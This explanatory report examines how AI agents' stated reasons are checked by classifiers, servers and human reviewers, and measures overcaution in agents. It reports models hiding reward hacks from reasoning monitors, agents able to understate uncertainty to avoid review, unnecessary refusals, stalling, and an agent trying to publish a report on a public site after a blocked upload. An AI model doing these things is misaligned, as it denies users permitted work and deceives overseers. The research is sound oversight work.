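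In another common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, the model's reasoning should mention it, but often doesn't. Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint.

It is hard to say what these results imply for today's agents. The models in the table are old, and answering a quiz question isn't much like deciding whether to delete a file. Swapping the two things in a question also misses any rationalisation that doesn't end in a contradiction. Several developers now show the public only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outside researchers may be measuring the faithfulness of the summary rather than of the reasoning itself.

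### Hiding the reason from the judge

One response is to ignore what the agent says. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software first removes the agent's prose, the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and everything the tools return.

Anthropic was worried about claims such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". The classifier's greatest weakness is its tendency to mistake a vague request for consent. An agent that argues for a generous reading of the user's words would make that error more likely, even if it believed what it said.

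The classifier did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, which fits this worry. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict. The published comparison adds both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations, and it gives no figure for the decline.

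The version that saw only the tool calls blocked too much, because it could no longer see what the user had authorised.

Hiding the agent's prose and the tool results from the classifier can remove evidence that an action is justified. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Even if an honest agent explained that it had checked who owned the job, the classifier would receive neither the explanation nor the result of the check.

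The agent's reasoning can still be useful to a different monitor. Anthropic points out that a model that hides a bad motive can be caught if its action breaks a block rule, while a monitor that reads the chain of thought may catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a problem. It is safer to treat the reasoning as evidence of trouble than as reassurance, because an agent gains nothing by confessing falsely.

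### Treating the reason as a set of claims

AgentBouncer, the defence that shows its judge the agent's explanation, relies on the judge to recognise a bad one. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a way to use the explanation without believing it. The agent must fill in a form, and software on the server compares the entries with facts the agent doesn't control.

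| What the agent fills in | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|
| The kind of request it is serving | The intent certificate |
| The tool it has chosen | The official tool registry and the tools approved for this request |
| The permissions and rules it relies on | The current policy |
| The expected effect: which records, how many, which fields, what amount, where they go | The proposed call and the intent certificate |
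| The level of risk | The server's own risk rating |
| How uncertain it is | Nothing |
| Any untrusted content it depended on | The server's record of the current content |
| Digests of the request, the policy and the call | The current versions of all three |

(A digest is a short code computed from a record. It changes if the record changes, so an old digest shows that the agent is working from out-of-date information.)

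For numbers, the rule is

*b*(call) ≤ *b*(explanation) ≤ *b*(certificate)

where *b* is a limit, such as a number of records. Suppose the certificate lets the agent export up to 50 records. A call for 40 passes if the explanation gives a limit of 45. If the explanation gives a limit of 30, it understates the call, and if it gives 100, it goes beyond what the user authorised. The server denies both.

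Each comparison leads to one of three outcomes:

- Allow: every claim matches and the tool isn't high-risk.
- Review: the agent understated the risk, said it was very uncertain or left out evidence about policy, or the server can't find a fact it needs. High-risk tools also go to review, however good the form is.
- Deny: a claim contradicts a critical fact, such as the tool, the target, the size of the effect or the destination, or the agent failed to disclose untrusted content.

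An action sent to review becomes a draft that can't run. If a person approves it, the server is supposed to look up all the facts again, in case something changed while the draft was waiting. Zhu and Wang didn't test that step.

The form also has room for a short summary of the intent and for the agent's reason for choosing the tool. These entries are the closest to an ordinary reason. A human reviewer can read them, but they don't affect the server's decision.

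### An explanation can only tighten a decision

The server combines the verdict on the form with two others, one from ordinary access control and one from whatever limits the system places on effects. It orders the outcomes from allow to review to deny and takes the strictest:

final decision = max(access control, explanation, effect controls)

If the access control verdict is "review", the action stays at review even if the agent's explanation is perfect. The arrangement is default-deny because an action runs only when all three verdicts are "allow", and missing information never counts as a match.

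An agent therefore can't use a persuasive explanation to gain powers it didn't have, but it may still benefit from a misleading one. An agent that admits to being very uncertain is sent to review, so it might avoid review by hiding its uncertainty, and the server has no fact to check its declaration against. Zhu and Wang accept this limitation. They let a declaration of high uncertainty make the decision stricter but don't treat a declaration of low uncertainty as evidence.

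### The test on 96 contradictions

Zhu and Wang wrote 96 cases in which the form or the call contradicted a critical fact. The cases covered eight kinds of task, including exporting records, deleting them and creating an expense. They then compared four ways of handling the agent's reason.

| Requirement | Contradictions allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-empty reason | 60 | 62.5% |
| A completed form in the right format | 55 | 57.3% |
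| A form that matches the proposed call | 35 | 36.5% |
| A form that matches all the server's facts | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, accepting any non-empty reason stopped none of the contradictions. The 36 that didn't get through involved high-risk tools, which go to review whatever the agent writes. Requiring a fixed format stopped only five more, because a false statement can follow the format as easily as a true one.

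Comparing the form with the proposed call catches an agent that describes one action and attempts another, but not one that accurately describes an action nobody authorised. If the user wanted 10 records and the agent openly proposes to export 100, the form and the call agree. Detecting the problem requires a separate record of what the user asked for. Overeager actions are typically of this kind, so checking that the form matches the call probably wouldn't prevent many side effects.

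The zero in the last row shows that the software followed its own rules on cases its designers had written, since the same specification defined both the right answers and the checks. That result is useful because software often breaks its own rules, but it is weak evidence of how many false reasons from real agents would get through. The cases included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and the test data haven't been released.

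A second test used 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a public test set also used to test ToolFence. None of the four versions let an attack run immediately, because the banking tools involved were high-risk and needed review anyway. The full check denied the attacks instead of sending them to review. This difference may matter because people tire of reviewing. A reviewer who approved drafts as readily as Claude Code's users approve requests would let most of the attacks through.

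The larger weakness is that the facts on the server may be wrong. The tests supplied correct facts, but a real system may rely on a model to write its intent certificates, and models often name the wrong records. A form that matches a mistaken certificate still passes. Zhu and Wang also warn that a human reviewer may trust an action more because the form has been verified, even if the facts behind it are wrong.

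### How well models filled in the form

Zhu and Wang gave four models 12 invented tasks, each twice. Four tasks were straightforward, four contained a problem the model could fix in the form, and four involved an action that went beyond the request, so no accurate form could make it acceptable. Every model then got feedback and another attempt. For the four fixable tasks, the models also had to correct a form the researchers had deliberately filled in wrongly. The table counts the forms that led to the decision the specification required.

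| Model | First attempt | After feedback | Correcting a wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 7 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 7 of 8 |

DeepSeek's form was right whenever the model responded, and all its failures were outages at the hosting service. Nemotron usually produced output the software couldn't read. Qwen's results are the oddest, since it wrote 24 good forms from scratch but could rarely fix a bad one.

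The task was also easier than real work. The prompt contained the correct facts and an instruction to describe the action truthfully, so a model could score well by copying carefully. A working agent would have to find many of those facts itself.

Mistakes in the forms did no damage, as the server never allowed the action in 64 attempts at tasks that should have been denied. But an agent with Nemotron's record would be slow and irritating to use, because most of its forms would lead to a refusal or a request for review.

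### Google's training accident

If models differ this much, a developer may want to train an agent to give better reasons. That would put training pressure on what the agent writes, which Google has done by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for reward hacks was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

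According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

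By a rough calculation, the model's reasoning left out about four times as many hacks by the end as at the start. This assumes that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example. The reasoning would then have left out 112 hacks at the start and 459 by the end, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth, from 888 to 801. If this is roughly right, the 61% fall in telltale words came largely from a change in the model's vocabulary.

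In a comparable run after the thoughts were no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the thoughts caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. The mechanism is simple, though. A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut by leaving out the mention or by solving the problem without the shortcut, and leaving out the mention is usually easier.

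Dragan and Popa used the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have had similar trouble avoiding pressure on their models' reasoning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes how the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

### Training an agent to give acceptable reasons

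Google's accident involved a model's working notes, but the same thing could easily happen to formal justifications written for a judge. An agent rewarded whenever a judge accepts its reason will learn which reasons the judge accepts. Some of that learning may improve its actions. But if the judge goes by how plausible a reason sounds, the agent can earn the same reward with less effort by wording its reasons better.

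The danger is smaller when the reward depends on claims that software can verify. An agent that names the wrong file fails the check however well it writes, so training it to pass should teach it to name files accurately. A cautious developer could reward accuracy in the entries that software can check and keep the free text and the chain of thought out of the reward.

An agent can also learn from refusals during a single session. Auto mode tells the agent why it blocked an action, which helps an honest agent find a safer alternative but could also help an agent set on the blocked action find wording that gets it approved. Zhu and Wang suggest giving the agent a vaguer explanation of a refusal than the one in the audit log.

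In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control the content of their reasoning. Until recently this was somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked would probably struggle to keep a bad motive out of it.

This reassurance may not last. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can increase models' control over their written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. Models that are better at predicting text can also work out more without writing anything down. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.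 Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model available in October, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can shape its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so to deceive anyone, but developers can no longer assume that it is unable to.

### What a server can check

A longer version of the disk agent's reason for deleting the backup can be split into separate claims.

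| Claim | Kind of claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm deleting last year's backup" | Target | Read the path in the command |
| "and nothing else" | Scope | List every file the command would affect |
| "which takes up 40 GB" | Amount | Measure it |
| "as you asked" | Authority | Find a message or permission that covers the deletion |
| "You won't miss it" | Expected benefit | No record settles this |
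| "I'm only trying to free space" | Motive | No record settles this |

Software can check the target, scope and amount before the command runs, provided it can work out what the command will do. Authority is harder to check. Written permission that names the backup is enough, but an instruction like "free some space" has to be interpreted.

Part of the expected benefit can be checked too. The server can look for a second copy of the backup, and finding one would remove most of the risk. It can't look up how much the user values the old files or how likely the user is to need them. After the deletion, the system could compare the agent's prediction with the result and record how often the agent is right. That record would be useful for thousands of small predictions about disk space, but it wouldn't help if the agent deleted a backup that turned out to be irreplaceable.

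We can't yet determine an agent's motive from its behaviour, because the same behaviour can fit two purposes, as when a physician profits from a justified referral. An agent's stated motive can still count against it. If it writes that it is deleting a backup to hide an earlier mistake, that is a good reason to stop it, but a statement that it only wants to help should not change the decision.

If there is a record of what the user authorised, a permission test doesn't have to rely on what the agent says. A benefit test needs an estimate of the action's benefit, which no record contains, so its designer has to trust the agent's estimate or get one from another source.

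## Whether requiring a reason makes agents too cautious

A default-deny rule blocks any action whose reason the system can't confirm, even if the action is good. An agent can also hold back without an outside check, as when a heavy impact penalty leaves it idle.

Overcaution takes three forms. The disk agent might refuse to clear a cache that the user told it to clear. It might ask for permission the user has already given. Or it might clear one cache and stop before deleting the other temporary files. Researchers have to measure these separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another. For example, an agent that must ask before refusing will probably ask more often.

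### Refusing acceptable work

A low completion rate doesn't show whether an agent refused tasks or couldn't do them. To address this, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) wrote the tasks in *AgentBoundary* in sets of four that use the same tools and similar steps: an ordinary task, an openly harmful one, one that looks risky but is authorised, and one that looks routine but is forbidden. They tested 17 combinations of model and framework on 1,000 sets. The table shows five of these combinations.

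| Agent | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks | Stayed safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen rows suggest that most of these failures come from caution. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, so the tasks can't have been too hard for a model of that size. But it was unsafe on a third of the forbidden ones. The trade-off between safety and completing authorised tasks varies between models. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many authorised ones.

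Yang and colleagues deliberately made the authorised tasks look suspicious, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Refusals of ordinary tasks seem much rarer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), six of seven open models refused fewer than 1% of regular agent tasks. The rate rose for most models when the conversation already contained refusals. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of regular tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B still refused fewer than 1%. An agent that a strict check keeps blocking might also give up on acceptable work, but the experiment did not test this, because it planted refusals written as the model's own rather than blocks from outside.

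Outside checks can make agents refuse more authorised tasks. Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, which writes a small program to approve or block tool calls, to four of the models they tested. Completion of authorised tasks that looked risky fell from 28.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.5% to 26.8% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. It barely changed for Gemini 3.5 Flash and rose slightly for Qwen3.5-397B. The permission systems described earlier, AIRGuard and ToolFence, lowered completion of legitimate tasks by 0 to 18 percentage points.

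Agents also act when they should hold back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should carry out and another that contains a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. On average, the models went ahead correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly only 59.1% of the time. Seven of them cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at going ahead.

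Which mistake matters more depends on how common each kind of task is. Suppose agents should go ahead with 95 of every 100 requests. At the average rates, they would wrongly hold back on about 18 of those and wrongly go ahead with about two of the other five. A rule that made agents slightly more reluctant could cause more failures than it prevented, though the ones it prevented might be more serious.

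### Asking the wrong questions

An agent that lacks a justification can ask its user for one. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents ask. A language model played 44 users, who put 74 web tasks into their own words and often left out details. Nine models attempted the tasks and could ask up to five questions in each run.

Most of the 609 questions the models asked were useless. Of the total, 53% were about something the user had already said, 23% were about nothing the task required, and only 24% were about something the user had left out. The models also asked too few useful questions, with fewer than one question of any kind for every four runs, even though their average completion score fell from 0.689 on the original instructions to 0.441 on the users' versions.

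Making an agent ask doesn't solve this. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question, the model did not recover the lost score. A default-deny rule that sends an agent to its user doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask a good question.

A fair measure therefore has to penalise both kinds of error. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1:

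Ask-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and *R* is the share of the obstacles that its questions resolve. Suppose a task has four obstacles. If an agent asks ten questions and only three are relevant, each resolving a different obstacle, then *P* = 0.3 and *R* = 0.75, and the agent scores 0.43. If it had asked only four questions, including the same three relevant ones, it would have scored 0.75.

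Training can reduce the number of questions an agent asks without reducing its success. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained to ask programmers only about things that affect the task and that they can answer. On incomplete software requests, it matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Agents that readily ask questions also don't always finish less work. In Overeager-Bench, OpenHands, the framework that asks before continuing, completed as many tasks as its rivals.

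### Stopping before the work is done

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) provides the clearest case of an agent waiting for permission it doesn't need. Agents had to write a whole Python library from a long description, with nobody available to answer questions. GPT-5 never declared the work finished in 84.5% of the 104 tasks, compared with 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 tended to set up part of the library, ask whether it should proceed, and wait. Both percentages also include runs that timed out, so they somewhat overstate how often the agents waited.

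Those models are old, but the behaviour hasn't disappeared. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project. It wrote a hypothesis, ran no experiments, and stopped after about 65 seconds with the words "Ready for your next instruction."

Most early stopping seems to have other causes, though. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle patients' cases, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent said it was finished when required work remained. The main cause was that agents couldn't find the route to a solution. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), early exits made up 19% of unresolved runs and often reflected overconfidence. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished isn't being cautious, and looser permissions wouldn't help it.

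The software around a model can greatly affect how much work an agent completes. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18% of 50 finance tasks in one agent configuration and 84% in another, which was based on OpenAI's Codex. If a company adds a permission test and changes this software at the same time, it can't tell which change caused a fall in completed work.

Some stops that look like failures are what the user wanted. Li and colleagues simulated a retired person who was hiring a freelancer and wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything went out. The agent, MiniMax M3, stopped before sending the offer. The automatic checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send it, but the simulated user gave the agent five out of five. Of 343 runs that lost points on tasks such as sending or buying something, 138 were correct stops of this kind. A benchmark that only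 checks whether the agent finished would therefore make a rule that agents ask first look more harmful than it is.

### When people approve everything

Asking a person for approval is a weak safeguard if the person always says yes. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

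A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. What users do to their settings is better evidence that they find the prompts a burden:

- The share of command-line users with standing permissions for shell commands, about half in June 2026, was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
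- 5% of these users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language.
- 62% had either switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

So a quarter of sessions in a product with a default-deny mode began under default-permit without even a harm screen. Some of those users may work in isolated environments where little can go wrong. Still, designers should compare the two defaults as people use them, because a strict rule that half of its users have loosened may protect them less than a milder rule that they leave alone.

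### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional software testers through a research company to find out how well people review permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

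The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents the decline as a sign of fatigue, which probably explains some of it. But even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would leave most of the problem in place. The testers may not have been reading the prompts, or may not have recognised the danger.

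The study's participants also had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic, which ran the study, also had an interest in the result, since it sells the classifier and was about to make it the default.

The study compares two reviewers, not two defaults, since both examined each dangerous command before it could run. It also measured only how many of these commands each reviewer missed, so a reviewer who refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 and still been useless. The 0.4% wrongful-block rate from Anthropic's March tests suggests that the classifier doesn't block indiscriminately, but those tests used different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

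A default-deny rule that relies on a person to approve each step may stop very little. But the weakness is in the reviewer rather than the rule, so the rule could still work with a better reviewer.

### An analogy: doctors who must write a reason

Medicine has tested the effect of demanding reasons more rigorously than AI research has. The comparison is only an analogy, because doctors have years of training and a reputation to protect, while a language model can easily produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

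A trial by Meeker and colleagues, published in 2016, tested a prompt that asked clinicians for a written justification when they prescribed antibiotics for an illness that antibiotics don't treat, such as a common cold. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (2017), the trial covered 47 practices, and the prompt reduced prescribing compared with the control group. Emails comparing clinicians with their peers also reduced it.

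The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes how the researchers separated these effects. They randomly assigned whole practices to the eight possible combinations of three measures, from none to all three. They could then compare practices that had the justification prompt with practices that didn't, whatever other measures each received.

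The trial gives little information about overcaution, because it targeted prescriptions that patients shouldn't have had. A broader review, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, looked at eight randomised trials in children with respiratory infections. Measures that made clinicians accountable reduced or improved prescribing more consistently than other measures did. In the trials that reported these outcomes, less prescribing did not lead to more repeat visits, hospital admissions or worsening symptoms.

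This is a fairly good result for requiring reasons, but it depended on knowing in advance which prescriptions were suspect. The prompt appeared only for certain diagnoses, so clinicians did not have to justify every prescription. An agent's designer could similarly ask for reasons only in categories where agents often overstep, such as deleting files that the user didn't name.

### An analogy: drugs that need approval first

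Prior authorisation is closer to default-deny. An American insurer may refuse to pay for certain drugs until the patient's doctor fills in a form explaining why the patient needs them. The insurer generally takes one to five working days to reply. The form is meant to give the insurer information and, because it takes effort to fill in, to discourage doctors from applying when the benefit is small.

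Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied approval requirements in Medicare's drug programme for older Americans in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*. The programme assigns many low-income members to an insurance plan at random, and plans restrict different drugs, so the researchers could compare similar people whose plans did or didn't require approval for the same drug. These members pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price hardly affected their choices.

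Requiring approval reduced the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who went without it received a related drug, and the other half did not. The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending, or 3.6% of the total, and cost about $10 in paperwork. Brot and colleagues based the paperwork figure on earlier studies because their own data didn't include it.

The savings clearly exceeded the administrative cost, but patients may still have lost something they needed. Brot and colleagues estimated what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. The loss was about $56 per person per year if the approval process screened out only the patients who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if it screened out patients at random. Subtracting these losses from the net saving of $86 leaves a gain of about $30 in the first case and a loss of about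 $121 in the second. The effects on health were too uncertain to show whether the patients were better or worse off.

So the rule's value depends much more on whether it stops the right cases than on the cost of the forms. For agents, this suggests that wrongly blocked actions may matter more than the time a permission test takes. However, unlike patients, wrongly blocked agents can often try again in seconds.

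Brot and colleagues also simulated a rule that required approval for every drug. The extra paperwork would have cost more than the rule saved. Insurers had required approval for expensive drugs with few suitable patients, for which the paperwork is worthwhile. In 2015, the restrictions covered about 4% of prescriptions but 20% of net drug spending. The equivalent for an agent would be to require a reason for dropping a database but not for listing a folder.

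### Reviewing the plan

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask the user to approve the whole plan at the start. The user then makes one decision instead of what might be dozens, and can see what the steps would do together.

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous ones, because users can also reject a plan when they prefer a different design. Anthropic did not report whether people notice a harmful step in a plan, but it could test this by repeating the tester study with the dangerous command in a plan instead of a prompt.

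Even careful plan review can't catch a mistake the agent makes later, while carrying out the plan. The developer whose drive Google's coding tool wiped had asked it to clear a project's cache, and a plan to clear the cache would have looked fine. Each command would therefore still need to be checked, though a classifier could do that.

### Asking only about what can't be undone

Another option is to interrupt the user only for irreversible actions. The user would get fewer prompts, and each would matter more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some Claude Code customers already do something similar. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both examples are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers,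 and neither was a test of the idea.

Agents are not good judges of when to ask. Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only involved reading or reporting, so they were no more careful when a mistake would have had consequences. Software outside the agent would therefore have to identify the irreversible actions.

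In the tester study, people stopped only 17% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so cutting the number of prompts probably won't be enough by itself. A weekly prompt that explained what the user stood to lose might do better, but the study didn't include one.

### Letting a blocked agent try another way

A wrongful block does less damage if the agent can continue. Even a low error rate adds up. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, and the errors are independent, a session of 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. Stopping the session each time would make long tasks very unreliable.

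OpenAI's Auto-review works on this principle. It lets Codex run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and has a second agent review requests to go beyond it. OpenAI reported that, on its internal traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of those requests and sessions stopped for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The newsletter Claw Times gives a small sample from the same data, in which the reviewer rejected seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue after four rejections and stopped for the user after the other three.

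That sample is too small to give a reliable recovery rate, and the approval rate doesn't show how many rejections were mistaken. Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of a related idea. They had a small trained model correct the agent's reasoning just before it acted, rather than block a tool call, and the agent then chose its next action again. Across ten combinations of model and framework, completion of authorised tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4.

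For GPT-5.5, completion doubled to 57.8% and safety on the forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%. But its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Another drawback of the method is that a second model rewrites the agent's reasoning, so anyone who monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble is partly reading the second model's words.

An agent's second attempt at a task can also be worse than its first. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If an agent may try another method after the first fails, that method needs a check too.

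## Whether requiring a benefit cuts wasted actions

A harm screen, however accurate, lets through useless actions that do no damage, as the second scan of the disk showed.

A benefit test can stop them. With expected harm written as a separate term, an agent may take action *a* only if

E[G(*a*)] − C(*a*) − E[H(*a*)] > V(∅)

G is the gain, C the time and money spent acting, H the harm, and V(∅) the value of doing nothing. V(∅) is often zero. In that case a repeated scan fails the test, because it gains nothing and costs a few cents, which puts the left side just below zero. But if the disk will soon fill up and crash a program at a cost of $50, V(∅) is −$50. An action that prevents the crash can then pass even if it costs $10 and gains nothing else.

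### When more thinking is worth its cost

An agent also spends time and money deciding what to do. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built an Othello program that weighed the benefit of searching further against the time it would take. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

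Their measure is called the value of computation. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the definition from their later book, which in simplified notation is

V(*S*) = U(α_S) − U(α) − T(*S*)

Here α is the action the agent would take now, α_S is the one it would choose after computation *S*, U measures how good each action is, and T is the penalty for the time *S* takes. The agent doesn't know a computation's result in advance, so it has to estimate this value. It should keep computing while some computation has a positive value, then act. Thinking is wasted if the time penalty exceeds the gain, or if no result could change the action. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws on an older theory by Ronald Howard, which values outside information in a similar way.

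A benefit test is itself a computation, so it too is worth running only if it might stop the action and is expected to save more resources than it uses. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that working out the best set of computations can be very hard. But a rough answer may be enough. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that crude estimates of a measurement's value saved a lot of computing with little loss in the quality of the results.

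### A thousand invented actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions:

- 800 are useful and harmless
- 150 are useless and harmless
- 20 are useful but harmful
- 30 are useless and harmful

The harm screen stops 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The benefit test, which ignores harm to keep the example simple, accepts 95% of the useful actions and 20% of the useless ones. All these figures are invented. The table shows how many actions go ahead, assuming the two checks make independent errors.

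| Check | Good actions | Wasted actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm screen alone | 784 | 147 | 10 |
| Benefit test alone | 760 | 30 | 25 |
| Both | 745 | 29 | 5 |

The benefit test alone is worse than the screen alone in this example, because it lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. To find out whether it is worth adding to the screen, let a good action be worth 1, a wasted one cost 0.1 and a harmful one cost *H*. The totals are then:

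- Screen alone: 784 − 14.7 − 10*H*
- Both checks: 744.8 − 2.9 − 5*H*

Adding the benefit test is worthwhile when a harmful action does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a good action does good (5*H* > 27.4).

Reducing waste doesn't justify the test by itself. The test prevents about 118 wasted actions, avoiding a total loss of 11.8, but it also blocks 39 good ones. To balance that, the loss from each wasted action would have to be a third of the value of a good one. A long paid computing job might waste that much, but a disk scan wouldn't.

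Nearly all the harmful actions that the benefit test stops are useless. Overeager actions are often useful for the task, so a test like this would miss most of them. If all 50 harmful actions in the example were useful, the test would stop an average of only 0.5 of the ten that pass the screen, and *H* would have to exceed 55.

These figures leave out the cost of running the benefit test on all 941 actions that pass the screen. If each check costs 0.01, the threshold for *H* rises from 5.5 to 7.4, and if each costs 0.05, it rises to 14.9. Even a test that never blocked a good action would save only 11.8 on waste, so to break even on waste alone, each check could cost at most about an eighth as much as a wasted action. A designer can reduce the total cost of checking by testing only expensive actions, much as insurers require approval mainly for expensive drugs.

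The two checks are also unlikely to make independent errors if the same language model runs both. If the model classifies a harmful command as harmless, it may also classify it as useful. If the benefit test caught only two of the ten harmful actions that pass the screen, *H* would have to exceed 13.7. But shared errors can also help. If the 16 good actions that the screen wrongly blocks are among the 40 that the benefit test would refuse, adding the test blocks only 24 more good actions, and the threshold for *H* falls to about 2.4.

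### Tool calls that the model didn't need

Most research on wasted actions concerns calls to search engines, calculators and similar tools. *SMART* (2025) counted a tool call as overuse if the model could have answered correctly from its own knowledge. Under this definition, whether a call is needed depends on the model as well as the question, and researchers usually measure this by making the model answer without the tool.

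In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often models used tools on simple school-level maths problems. They counted a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. On these problems, the models averaged 0.93 tool calls per problem. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10, while one open model trained for tool use averaged 3.09.

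Most models also did worse on simple problems when they had tools. Average accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for the leading commercial and open models, and by 14.5 points for a group of smaller open ones. On hard problems, the leading models' accuracy rose from 16% to 46%. The drops and the rise are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to score the models without tools. A few lucky guesses in those attempts could put a problem in the simple group and raise the no-tool score there.

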